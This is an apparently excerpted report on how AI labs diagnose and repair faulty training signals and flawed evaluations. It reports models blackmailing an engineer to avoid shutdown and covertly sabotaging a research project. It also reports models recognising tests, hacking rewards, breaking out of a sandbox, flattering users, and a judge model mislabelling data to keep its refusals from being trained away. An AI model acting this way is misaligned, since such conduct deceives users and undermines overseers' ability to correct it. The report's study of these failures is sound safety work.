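In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) draw on Microsoft's experience to argue for repeated cycles of testing and repair. They argue that no training can guarantee safety, because if a model has any chance of producing a harmful response, some prompt will draw it out. Developers can only make attacks cost more than they are worth, which they do through these cycles. The researchers also note that testers often can't tell why a prompt produced a harmful response or which other prompts would work too. Even then, a developer can train against the attack it has seen, but the fix can create new risks, which is another reason to keep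 testing.

Engineers can find the cause more often when the flaw is in ordinary software. In one of Microsoft's cases, an outdated video component could have let attackers reach internal systems. The product's developers removed the known flaw by updating the component, and they limited the damage similar flaws could do by cutting the component off from the network.

A find-and-fix cycle determines how often a developer tests and corrects a model, but not what the developer corrects. Anthropic also uses a cycle, and it looks for the cause of a failure before each fix.

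### Three explanations for blackmail

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes took harmful actions in tests of "agentic misalignment", which placed them in fictional scenarios as agents with tools such as email. In the best-known scenario, the model finds a company's plan to shut it down and evidence of an engineer's affair. Some models, including Anthropic's Claude 4 models, threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer cancelled the shutdown.

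Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations:

- **Faulty safety training:** the training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless had accidentally encouraged this behaviour.
- **Side effects of other training:** Claude had picked it up from training for other purposes, such as improving its capabilities.
- **Gaps in safety training:** the training had not covered such situations, so Claude fell back on what it had learned from its original training text, which includes many stories about dangerous AI.

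They concluded that the gaps were largely responsible. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all of its safety data consisted of chat conversations without tools. This had been enough for models that people mostly used for chat, but not for agents. The researchers offer several kinds of evidence:

- In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. This suggests that the safety training had shaped the "Claude" character more than the model's general expectations of AI.
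- Training on 14 million tokens (words or parts of words) of fiction about well-behaved AI reduced misbehaviour, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail and the later training was the same.
- Better examples in the safety data also reduced misbehaviour.
- Misbehaviour kept falling during reinforcement learning, even in a model that had received none of the new training. If the rewards were teaching Claude to blackmail people, it should have risen.
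- Adding tool descriptions and more varied instructions to chat exercises made misbehaviour fall faster, although Claude never needed the tools.

Most of this evidence shows that a remedy worked, but a remedy can work without reversing the original cause. For example, stories about good AI might offset a bad reward. The reinforcement learning runs used only exercises aimed at harmlessness, so they could not show whether training for other skills had contributed. Adding tools to the exercises tested the suspected gap most directly, but the improvement was small.

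### Right actions and the reasons for them

Kutasov and colleagues first tried the obvious patch of training on scenarios like the tests, in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They generated such scenarios and collected about 10,000 transcripts in which Claude declined the unethical option. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on these transcripts lowered its average rate of misbehaviour across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) from 22% to only 15%.

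Next, the researchers kept the same kind of scenario but improved the responses by giving Claude extra instructions while generating them, for instance to think carefully about the role of AI and be open about its uncertainty. They removed these instructions before training. In the new responses, Claude still declined to misbehave but more often discussed its values and ethical obligations. Training on the best set of these responses lowered the rate to about 3%. The researchers saw similar results after cutting the datasets to 8,000 transcripts each, so the difference did not come from the amount of data.

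Their best dataset moved further from the tests. A user faces an ethical dilemma and asks Claude for advice, while Claude itself has nothing to gain and takes no action. In one conversation, a security engineer for a power grid asks how far automated defences should be able to act without human approval. The researchers generated the dataset in six steps:

1. Divide Claude's constitution into sections.
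2. Invent a difficult situation related to each section.
3. Have Claude draft the user's request.
4. Have Claude improve the request.
5. Generate a response using instructions based on the constitution.
6. Have Claude rewrite the response to match the relevant section more closely.

| Training data | Average misbehaviour rate |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, right actions (30 million tokens) | 15% |
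| Test-like scenarios, right actions with ethical reasoning (about 29 million tokens) | About 3% |
| More of the same (about 85 million tokens) | About 1% |
| Advice on ethical dilemmas (3 million tokens) | About 1% |
| Advice, without improving the requests | 2% |
| Advice, without rewriting the responses | 19% |

Three million tokens of advice therefore achieved as much as 85 million tokens of test-like data. But the subject of the advice data was not enough by itself. Without the final rewriting step, the rate was almost as high as with no extra training. Rewriting every response to match the constitution resembles a rule-level fix because it uses the written policy to improve a whole dataset, including responses that no test would have flagged.

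The researchers conclude that teaching principles can work better than demonstrating good behaviour alone, and that doing both works best. The experiments support this but don't isolate the effect of giving reasons, because rewriting may also have made the advice clearer or removed mistakes. A stricter test would compare responses of equal quality with and without an explanation.

### When a patch disables the test that found the fault

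Kutasov and colleagues also ran separate automated audits, which test for many kinds of misbehaviour in situations unlike the training data. The patch, training on test-like scenarios, did not reduce misbehaviour in these audits, a problem the main test could not reveal. In an older version of the audit, the model trained on advice had the best overall result.

The patch therefore made the remaining fault harder to find. Anthropic had been able to tell from the high blackmail rate that Claude's safety training had a wider gap, but the patch lowered the rate without closing the gap.

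Anthropic trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on the test-like scenarios. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell to near zero, but in situations very different from those in its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the Claude 4.6 models. Those later models also differed from Sonnet 4.5 in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments.

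A model can also get a low score because it recognises the test. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside tester of Sonnet 4.5, could not rule out that this partly explained the model's low deception rates. Anthropic withheld the full results of its Haiku 4.5 blackmail tests because the model often remarked that the scenarios were tests, according to a passage from Anthropic's report that the software developer Simon Willison quotes.

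Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the model's internal representations of "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger during training. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) report that Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed representations linked to recognising tests.

Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 both trained on scenarios like the tests, and both recognised the tests. The timing suggests that the training may have caused the recognition, but none of this evidence shows that it did. To find out, a developer could train two copies of a model, one with the test-like scenarios and one without, and compare how often each recognised a test.

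A team can guard against a misleading score by choosing its held-out tests before training. For instance, if the invented team trained on medical questions that the facts can't settle, it could hold out similar questions about law or finance.

Kutasov and colleagues make an exception for narrow faults, such as a weakness to one particular jailbreak, where they consider direct training sensible. Anthropic has also studied ways to block a new class of jailbreak quickly after seeing a few examples. It is difficult to know whether a fault is narrow, but a team can check by testing the unpatched model in situations that are related to the failure but look different. If the model handles those well, a patch may be enough.

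### Teaching a model its rules and the reasons for them

If reasons help a model to generalise, a developer could teach those reasons before showing the model any examples. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs that followed it. This lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and in a smaller model the benefit lasted through reinforcement learning.

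*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea by training two copies of a small model on documents that explained the same cheese preferences in different ways. One set of documents attributed the preferences to valuing affordable products, and the other to pro-American values. Both copies were then trained on identical conversations expressing those preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. Afterward, the first model favored affordable options in art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. Since the conversations were the same, the explanations had determined what each model learned from them.

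The researchers then used the method against agentic misalignment. They trained two versions of Qwen, an open model, on documents explaining why an AI should accept being replaced, followed by examples of good behaviour in simple conversations. The misbehaviour rate fell from 68% to 5% in the first model and from 54% to 7% in the second. Training on examples that included step-by-step reasoning, but without the documents, reduced the rates only to 48% and 14%. But with much more data, the examples alone also brought the second model's rate close to zero, so for that model the documents mainly reduced the number of examples needed.

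Li and colleagues also compared ways of writing the policy. They started with five rules and added either explanations of each rule or more detailed subrules of the same total length. Both additions reduced misbehaviour and made the models less likely to misuse a safety rule to justify harm. In one model, the rate of such misuse fell from 20% with the bare rules to 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. A team that finds labelers or judges misusing a rubric could try explaining a clause's purpose before adding more exceptions, though this experiment concerned training documents, not grading.

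The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why those values matter* reports that Li and colleagues studied only one kind of misalignment and did not test whether the effect persists after reinforcement learning.

OpenAI had less success with a related method. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), its researchers trained one copy of a model on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behaved well and another on the same number about systems that behaved badly. The first copy did better on multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, but the difference largely disappeared on more realistic tests. In chat, both copies did as well as or better than a model trained without the documents, and all three were about equal when acting as agents.

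OpenAI deliberately left out safety training after the documents. This may explain part of the difference, because Li and colleagues found that documents alone achieved much less than documents combined with examples of good behaviour. But the stories in Kutasov and colleagues' experiment helped even when only general chat training followed, so the documents' content probably matters too. Researchers have not yet established which features make the documents work.

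### When the reward itself encourages cheating

Explaining good behaviour may not be enough if another part of training rewards bad behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their methods might not prevent reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating instead of completing the task.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes a disproportionate share of misbehaviour to flawed training environments. An environment is a task together with the system that scores it. Some flawed environments let a model cheat, and others set tasks that are impossible to complete honestly.

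To test the effect, Anthropic trained a large model on 80 real environments with known opportunities for cheating. In simulations based on recent security incidents, the model then broke out of its simulated test environment, attacked simulated outside systems and tampered with its own reward. Outside computer tasks, it also gave dangerous biological advice to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's released models misbehaved less in the security simulations.

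The comparison with the earlier version is good evidence that the flawed environments caused the change. But the experiment concentrated flaws that would normally make up a small part of training, so it doesn't show how much harm a few of them would do.

Chat-based safety training and repairs to an environment address different causes. More chat examples of familiar refusals would probably not have closed the gap in Claude 4's training for work with tools. A hackable environment will keep rewarding the cheating that other training is meant to discourage until developers correct its task or scoring system. Anthropic found that exercises aimed at good behaviour can substantially reduce reward hacking, so developers have reason to use them alongside repairs.

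After several Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests, Anthropic investigated why one of them, Claude Mythos 5, had treated strong evidence that it was on the real internet as part of a simulation. The company found similar biased reasoning during reinforcement learning, but it did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the rewards were not directly teaching it. Anthropic found no single root cause, but adding more exercises aimed at good behaviour still reduced biased reasoning on a held-out test.

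Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed how serious the problem was. None had combined mixed signals about whether a system was real with a task that had no permitted solution. Anthropic has since added such scenarios to its regular tests. Such tests are most useful if the developer doesn't train on close copies of them.

### Failures still appearing in summer 2026

Lynch and colleagues looked for new failures in more recent models from six companies. They used an AI system to run simulated workplaces, read the transcripts, and then tested the most worrying scenarios 20 times per model.

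In one scenario, the model worked on a research project that it had objected to. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Claude Opus 4.8 interfered in five runs, always openly. The researchers had searched for scenarios that produced failures, so these rates don't describe ordinary use. Even a model with no failures in 20 runs could have a true failure rate of up to about 16%.

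A patch for one failure could also encourage the opposite one. In another scenario, a company founder asks the model to help hide a suspicious payment from investors. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 altered company records in 13 of 20 runs, but in some runs it sent private information from the founder's computer to a lawyer or warned the investors without permission. Training only on examples of resisting fraud might make such unauthorised action more common. OpenAI's Model Spec already covers both failures with the principle that the model should refuse to help but should not appoint itself to enforce the law.

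The researchers also found a systematic error in LLM judges that directly affects the feedback pipeline. They gave judges 18 transcripts in which Claude had refused, on ethical grounds, to help with political surveillance or with experiments meant to distress AI systems. The judges had to label whether Claude had followed its operator's instructions, and the correct answer was always no. The prompt added that developers would use transcripts with that label to train future models not to behave this way.

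Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 attempts. In its written reasoning, it sometimes acknowledged the refusal but argued against training it away. When the researchers reversed the stated consequence, so that the wrong label would discourage refusals, the error rate fell to 16.7%. The transcripts were the same, so the stated use of the labels must have caused much of the error. Judge models from other companies made this mistake far less often, but the researchers had chosen subjects on which Claude models tend to have strong views.

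The researchers tried three changes to the judge's task:

- **Removing the consequence:** without the sentence about training, Mythos Preview's error rate fell to 27.8%.
- **Tightening the rubric:** a definition stating that even an ethical refusal counts as not following instructions lowered the rate to 6.7%, with the original consequence still in place. But in another 75.6% of attempts the model gave no valid label, mostly because it refused to choose.
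- **Allowing the judge to decline:** with the original rubric, this lowered the error rate to 4.4%, but no Claude judge gave any correct labels. They either declined or answered wrongly.

With the tighter rubric, Mythos Preview produced a valid label in only 22 of 90 attempts, and six of those labels (27%) were wrong. If a team discarded the missing labels but divided the six errors by all 90 attempts, it would get an error rate of about 7%, badly underestimating the rate in the data it kept. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the correct label in 92.2% of attempts with the same rubric, so a team needs to retest a rewritten rubric whenever it changes the judge.

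## Incident reports on faulty training signals at AI laboratories

Incident reports describe faults that developers didn't expect, in models that people were already using or soon would be, whereas researchers running an experiment choose the fault and the correction. The reports can also show whether a fault came back in later models. OpenAI has published several such reports on faulty training signals since 2019.

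### Copied summaries, a reversed reward and vague instructions

OpenAI has given conflicting accounts of why its early summarising models copied their source texts. Its blog post *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) says the company "only asked [labelers] to ensure accuracy". But the instructions printed in the paper *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* said a good summary had to be useful, state the important points accurately and make sense on its own. None of the accounts mentions an instruction against copying, so the diagnosis that the instructions were incomplete still holds. But a team that relied on the blog post might have tried to fix the instructions by adding a request for the important points, which was already there.

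The labelers' choices suggest they also shared a habit of rewarding copied text. For 97% of Reddit posts and 89% of news articles, they preferred the first three sentences of the source to a human-written summary. The researchers thought the human summaries captured the overall message better.

The agreement figures also suggest that the labelers' errors may not have been purely random. When choosing the best of four summaries of a Reddit post, two labelers agreed 46% of the time, but a labeler and a researcher agreed only 38% of the time. If labelers had made only random errors, they should have agreed more often with the researchers, who were more consistent, than with one another. They did so in a separate task about positive writing, agreeing with one another 38% of the time and with researchers 44% of the time. The margins of error are wide enough for chance to explain these differences.

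OpenAI blamed the quality of the data and planned to collect labels in batches. Labels had typically come back about 30 minutes after the model wrote a sample, which left little time for quality control. OpenAI did not report retraining the summarisers with a corrected instruction.

Changing the starting model reduced copying without a new instruction. A model that had first learned to imitate human summaries copied whole sentences 6% of the time on Reddit posts and 30% on news articles. But its summaries were accurate for 11 of 30 Reddit posts and 20 of 30 news articles, while the model that mostly copied was accurate for 26 and 29. Copying had kept the summaries accurate, so an instruction against it could have made them less accurate.

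The reversed reward from the same project was a simpler fault, a coding bug. Reversing a reward usually produces gibberish, but this bug also reversed the sign of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, so the model kept writing fluent text while it learned to produce the worst content it could.

The andon cord that Ziegler and colleagues wanted would have helped only if labelers saw the model's current responses during training. The researchers also recommended collecting labels in batches, but then labelers would see nothing new until a round of training had finished. A team using batches would need another person or an automated system to check samples during the run.

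According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), underspecified instructions to labelers could lead the model to give advice on committing crimes or to refuse harmless requests. OpenAI added safety prompts and rule-based reward models, a forerunner of the method that Mu and colleagues later tested. It did not report what effect clearer instructions alone would have had.

### Sycophancy in GPT-4o

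On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April, the company knew something was wrong. That night it edited the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours, and OpenAI did not need to know the cause to carry it out.

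OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term user feedback. Days later, on 2 May, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributed it to a combination of changes, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, changes to the use of memory, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

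Changes to training can pass separate tests and still fail together. In a hypothetical example, the main reward scores an honest answer 0.6 points above a flattering one. One change to training raises the flattering answer's score by 0.4 points, and another raises it by 0.3. The honest answer still leads by 0.2 or 0.3 points with either change alone, but the flattering answer leads by 0.1 with both.

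A developer could test whether this happened by retraining the combined model several times, leaving out one change each time. In the example, leaving out either change would make the honest answer rank first again. OpenAI published no such test and called its explanation an early assessment. Its only claim about memory was that it seemed to make sycophancy worse in some cases.

The tests before release had the same weakness as the training signal. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and looked at measures such as their thumbs-up ratings and usage. A model trained to win thumbs-ups is likely to do well on a test that counts them. OpenAI's other behaviour tests also looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users seemed to like it, and later called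 this "the wrong call".

The 2 May post promised six improvements: launch approval, an optional early test with users, more weight on hands-on testing, better evaluations, closer checks against the Model Spec and clearer communication. None of them changes the reward. The earlier post promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to refine the training, but neither post explains what happened to the thumbs-up signal. Under the hospital ranking of corrective actions, a promise to give testers' impressions more weight is weak because it depends on people judging better next time. A rule that blocks a release if it fails a sycophancy test would be stronger.

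### Goblins in GPT-5.1 and later models

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a much less harmful fault in more detail. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI examined its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which OpenAI did not find especially alarming.

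The delay was understandable, because a rare word can almost triple in frequency and still be rare, and a developer that compares thousands of words before and after a release will find some large increases by chance. But the delay mattered, because GPT-5.5 began training before anyone had found the cause.

The habit became more noticeable with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated again. This time it found the mentions were concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt asked for playful language and enjoyment of the world's strangeness. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the word appeared about 78 times as often per response with Nerdy as without it.

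The system prompt could explain part of this, but OpenAI suspected that training had made it worse. The company used Codex, its coding agent, to compare responses written during reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with responses to the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the responses with creatures higher.

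Comparing responses to the same task rules out the explanation that creatures appear more often in tasks with high scores. It doesn't prove that the words themselves raised the score, because a response with a goblin may also be more playful in other ways. A more direct test would replace "goblin" with an ordinary word and score the response again. OpenAI did not give the number of datasets or the size of the score difference.

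The reward applied only to training with the Nerdy prompt, but as mentions increased with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI concluded that the habit had carried over from one setting to the other.

Later training could reinforce a habit in a model's responses, because developers often reuse those responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning examples for GPT-5.5. It also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons used in the same way, although most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

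OpenAI made four corrections, each of which could leave part of the problem in place:

| Correction | What it changed | What could remain |
|---|---|---|
| Retire the Nerdy personality | A setting that users could choose | The habit in the model |
| Remove the reward that favoured creatures | Future reinforcement learning | Examples already in the training data |
| Filter out training data with creature words | The examples that later models learn from | A reward for similar metaphors with other words |
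| Tell GPT-5.5 in Codex to avoid goblins | The instructions in one product | The habit in the model and in other products |

Mentions of goblins fell in GPT-5.4 after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. They rose again in GPT-5.5, which never had that personality, so removing the setting where the fault was concentrated had not kept it out of the next model. OpenAI added the instruction to the prompt after employees noticed the goblins while testing GPT-5.5 in Codex.

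OpenAI's most important corrections were removing the reward, a source-level fix, and filtering the data, a bulk item-level patch. It had good reason to combine them, since later models could learn the habit from old examples if the data went unfiltered, and training could produce new examples if the reward remained. But even if later models stopped mentioning goblins, OpenAI could not tell from that result how much each correction had contributed. It could find out by training four small models, one for each combination of keeping or removing the reward and filtering or not filtering the data. Its report gives no rate of goblin mentions for a model trained after both corrections.

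Filtering by word can also miss affected examples and remove legitimate ones. If the reward favoured whimsical comparisons in general, a model trained with it could start mentioning octopuses or badgers instead, and a search for goblins would miss them. Removing every example that mentions a frog would delete mostly legitimate text.

### One cause or several

OpenAI traced the goblins to one reward and the sycophancy to several changes made together. This may be partly because the goblins were easier to study. Mentions of goblins are easy to count, and most came from one setting. Flattery takes many forms and requires judgment to identify, and because the update changed several things at once, its cause was harder to isolate. OpenAI also had months to study the goblins, but published its account of the sycophancy a week after the update.

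The goblin habit also had more than one cause. It spread because the model carried it into other settings and because OpenAI reused responses as training examples. The analysis could stop at the reward, since OpenAI could remove it, or go on to examine why the reward favoured creatures. OpenAI does not explain whether human labels, an LLM judge or a written rubric produced the scores. If the scores came from a rubric that favoured playful language, the rewards for other personalities could have similar side effects, and a rule-level fix might prevent more of them than removing one reward.

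For sycophancy, the combination of changes matters more. A developer that removed only the thumbs-up signal might reduce the problem without learning how close the remaining changes were to causing it again. The developer would need to test all the changes together before each release, because separate tests had already missed the problem once.

### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 had another unexpected habit, which OpenAI calls "calculator hacking", of using its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for information. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) classifies this as reward hacking, which suggests that training had rewarded it, but does not identify the faulty reward.

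An OpenAI paper tests a way to find such habits before release. The researchers take real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next response. An automatic audit looks for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and a grader model counts the known kinds. Looking back, the researchers found that this method would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1. That is encouraging, but the result covers only one fairly common behaviour that they already knew about.

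OpenAI then added the behaviour to its checks. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), it appears as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations" among the behaviours that the company estimated before release to catch anything getting worse. The habit returned more strongly anyway. Williams and colleagues made a revised forecast after GPT-5.4's release but before they looked at how the model had behaved in real use. The table compares that forecast with the measured rates for calculator hacking and three other behaviours:

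| Behaviour, per 100,000 responses | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Misstating or inventing results from tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |

Calculator hacking more than tripled, although the forecast was that it would almost disappear. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between their simulation and the real product. They suspect the software they used to generate the responses was the main problem, and have since changed it. The same method correctly predicted that false claims about tools would triple, so it can be useful for predicting some faults even though it misses others.

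A fault this rare can go unnoticed in an overall score. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported that GPT-5.2 was deceptive in 1.6% of real traffic, significantly less than GPT-5.1. At 11 cases per 100,000 responses, calculator hacking would make up less than 1% of those deceptive responses. If it tripled and nothing else changed, the overall rate would rise only from 1.60% to about 1.62%.

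Emotional reliance raises a similar concern about the changes that followed the sycophancy incident. Williams and colleagues do not include sycophancy in the 20 behaviours they track, but encouraging unhealthy dependence on the model is closely related. OpenAI reported in the GPT-5.4 system card that the model did better than its predecessors in simulated conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. But in real use, it encouraged emotional reliance at about two and a half times the rate of GPT-5.2.

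The simulated users were deliberately difficult, so a model could improve in the simulations and still do worse in ordinary conversations. The increase could also come from changes in what people discussed with ChatGPT or in the system prompt. For many behaviours, rates varied more from week to week for the same model than between models.

For calculator hacking, the paper describes better ways to measure the fault but no correction to the training that caused it. Measurement can lead a developer to look for the cause or delay a release, but it doesn't stop the training signal from rewarding the behaviour again.

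### How far to trust company reports

Companies decide which incidents to describe and how much to reveal. OpenAI had little choice about reporting the sycophancy, because users had already noticed it, while the goblins were harmless and funny enough to publish with little risk. A fault that is embarrassing and hard for outsiders to see is less likely to appear in a report. OpenAI's products also have a very large audience, so more people can notice their faults. The number of published incidents is therefore a poor measure of which company has the most reliable training.

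None of these reports includes a comparison group to show what the correction achieved. OpenAI compared responses with and without goblins, and rates with and without the Nerdy prompt, but it did not compare otherwise identical models trained with and without the reward. Anthropic's blackmail experiments did compare models trained on different data. A company could publish similar comparisons on a small model without revealing much about its commercial training, although a small model might not develop the same fault.

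Some critics argue that these reports stop short of the underlying problem, which they think is that OpenAI trains models hard toward measured results, such as user approval or task scores, without paying enough attention to what else the models learn. Removing one reward leaves that practice in place. The criticism fits the sycophancy and goblin incidents, where rewarding one quality also produced an unwanted habit. But almost all reinforcement learning trains toward some measured result, so critics would need to say which change in practice would have prevented the incidents. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, makes a related objection about a different incident, praising OpenAI's openness but rejecting monitoring as a lasting solution to models that circumvent their restrictions.

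Outside reviewers can check a company's analysis of an incident, as they did after another mistake at OpenAI. During some of the reinforcement learning for recent models, the LLM judges that scored responses could also read the models' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Developers use this reasoning to detect misbehaviour, so rewarding or penalising it could teach a model to hide its intentions. OpenAI found no clear sign of this, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

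The AI safety research organisation Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. Redwood also noted that Anthropic had made the same mistake, so an investigation at one company would have been useful to the other, much as hospitals can learn more by analysing many accidents together.

The mistake could also make future incident reports understate deception. Williams and colleagues counted calculator hacking and other deceptive behaviour using a grader that could read the models' reasoning. If training taught a model to leave its intentions out of that reasoning, the reported rates could fall even if the model deceived users just as often.

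## Flawed test items in AI evaluations

Developers use evaluations to decide which version of a model to keep and whether it is safe to release, so a faulty test can cancel the benefit of better training data. A faulty item can mark a wrong answer as correct, or mark a correct answer as wrong because the reference answer is wrong or the grader requires something that isn't in the question.

Suppose a team rewrites the rubric clause "prefer the answer that settles the question" and trains a new model on the corrected labels, but the grader for its 500-item test still uses the old clause. On 20 items the facts can't settle the question, so the grader passes overconfident answers and fails careful ones. The old model passes 384 of the 480 sound items and all 20 faulty ones, scoring 80.8%. The new model passes 398 of the sound items and none of the faulty ones, scoring 79.6%. If the team keeps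 the model with the higher score, it loses the improvement. A team that rewrites a clause in its training rubric therefore has to check its tests for the same clause.

Item-level patches are easier to justify in evaluations than in training data. A test set is finite and usually small, so people can in principle check every item, and new labels with the same errors don't keep arriving. The history of several well-known test sets shows how well item-level patching works in practice.

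### The question behind ImageNet's labels

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) reports a study of ten popular test sets in which software flagged suspicious labels and people then checked them. It estimates that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, and at least 6% in the set it examined from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers used for years to compare image-recognition models.

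Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, studied how ImageNet's images were labelled. ImageNet's creators had searched the internet for pictures of each category and asked workers whether each picture contained an object of that category. A worker shown a desk with a computer on it could truthfully answer yes for either "desk" or "monitor". More than a fifth of the images contained objects from several categories, but the standard test accepted only one label per image. Changing the label from "desk" to "monitor" would only penalise a different set of models. The creators needed to ask workers to identify every object in the picture, or the main one.

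### Screening the items in SWE-bench

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can fix real software problems, using resolved issues from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, and has to edit the code. The edited code must then pass the tests that accompanied the original fix, which the model can't see.

This rule gave every item a ready-made grader, but the projects' developers had written their tests to check one particular fix. In one item, a user reports that a setting called "copy" has no effect. The hidden test passes only if the code gives a warning in the exact words the developers chose in a later discussion, so a sensible repair fails.

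OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an attempt to remove flawed items from SWE-bench. The company hired 93 developers to screen 1,699 items. Three developers checked each item for vague descriptions and for tests that might reject valid solutions, and OpenAI dropped the item if any of the three reported a serious fault. The developers flagged the tests in 61.1% of items and the description in 38.3%, and the screening removed 68.3% of items. OpenAI and SWE-bench's creators published 500 of the remaining items as SWE-bench Verified.

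The best score for OpenAI's model GPT-4o rose from 16% on the original test to 33.2% on the new one. The new test contained a larger share of easy tasks, which explains part of the rise. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as they should if the screening had removed impossible tasks.

The correction mattered for safety because OpenAI used SWE-bench to help judge whether its models were autonomous enough to be rated medium risk under its safety framework. A test that rejects correct answers makes a model look less capable, and so less dangerous, than it is.

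### What the screening missed

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI audited the 138 items that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), 59.4% of these items had serious faults:

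- **Tests too narrow (35.5%):** the tests required details of the original fix, such as the name of a new function, that the description didn't give.
- **Tests too wide (18.8%):** the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. In one item, the original fix solved three problems but the description covered only one.
- **Other faults (5.1%).**

The 59.4% applies only to the items OpenAI picked, which a strong model kept failing. That is about 82 items, or 16% of the test's 500. If all 82 were impossible to solve from the description, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, barely above the best model's score.

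Some models could also pass because they had evidently been trained on some of the material. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description didn't specify. The model's reasoning included the approximate software version that had introduced the parameter. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three reproduced details of some tasks or their solutions.

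The two faults make each other worse. A model that remembers the original fix gains most on items that nobody could solve from the description alone, so near the top of the scale, a higher score may mean better memory. Similarly, training on scenarios close to a test can lower the measured rate of blackmail without making a model behave better elsewhere. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own evaluations, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

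An audit that starts from failures can't find tests that are too easy to pass. *UTBoost* (2025) added new tests to SWE-bench Verified and found that the existing tests were insufficient for 26 of the 500 items. It also improved the parser, the program that reads the test results, and found annotation errors in 271 items. A fault in shared grading software can affect over half a test set, and repairing the software is easier than correcting 271 items by hand.

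### The same construction rule in a new test

The 2024 screening removed some items but did not change how the remaining ones were made, so each still relied on tests written for one particular fix. In February 2026, OpenAI recommended replacing the benchmark with SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks but also takes its tests from the history of software projects.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the company's audit of the replacement test. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task by running its tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the test. A second review, in which five engineers examined each flagged task, found 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI then withdrew its recommendation of the test.

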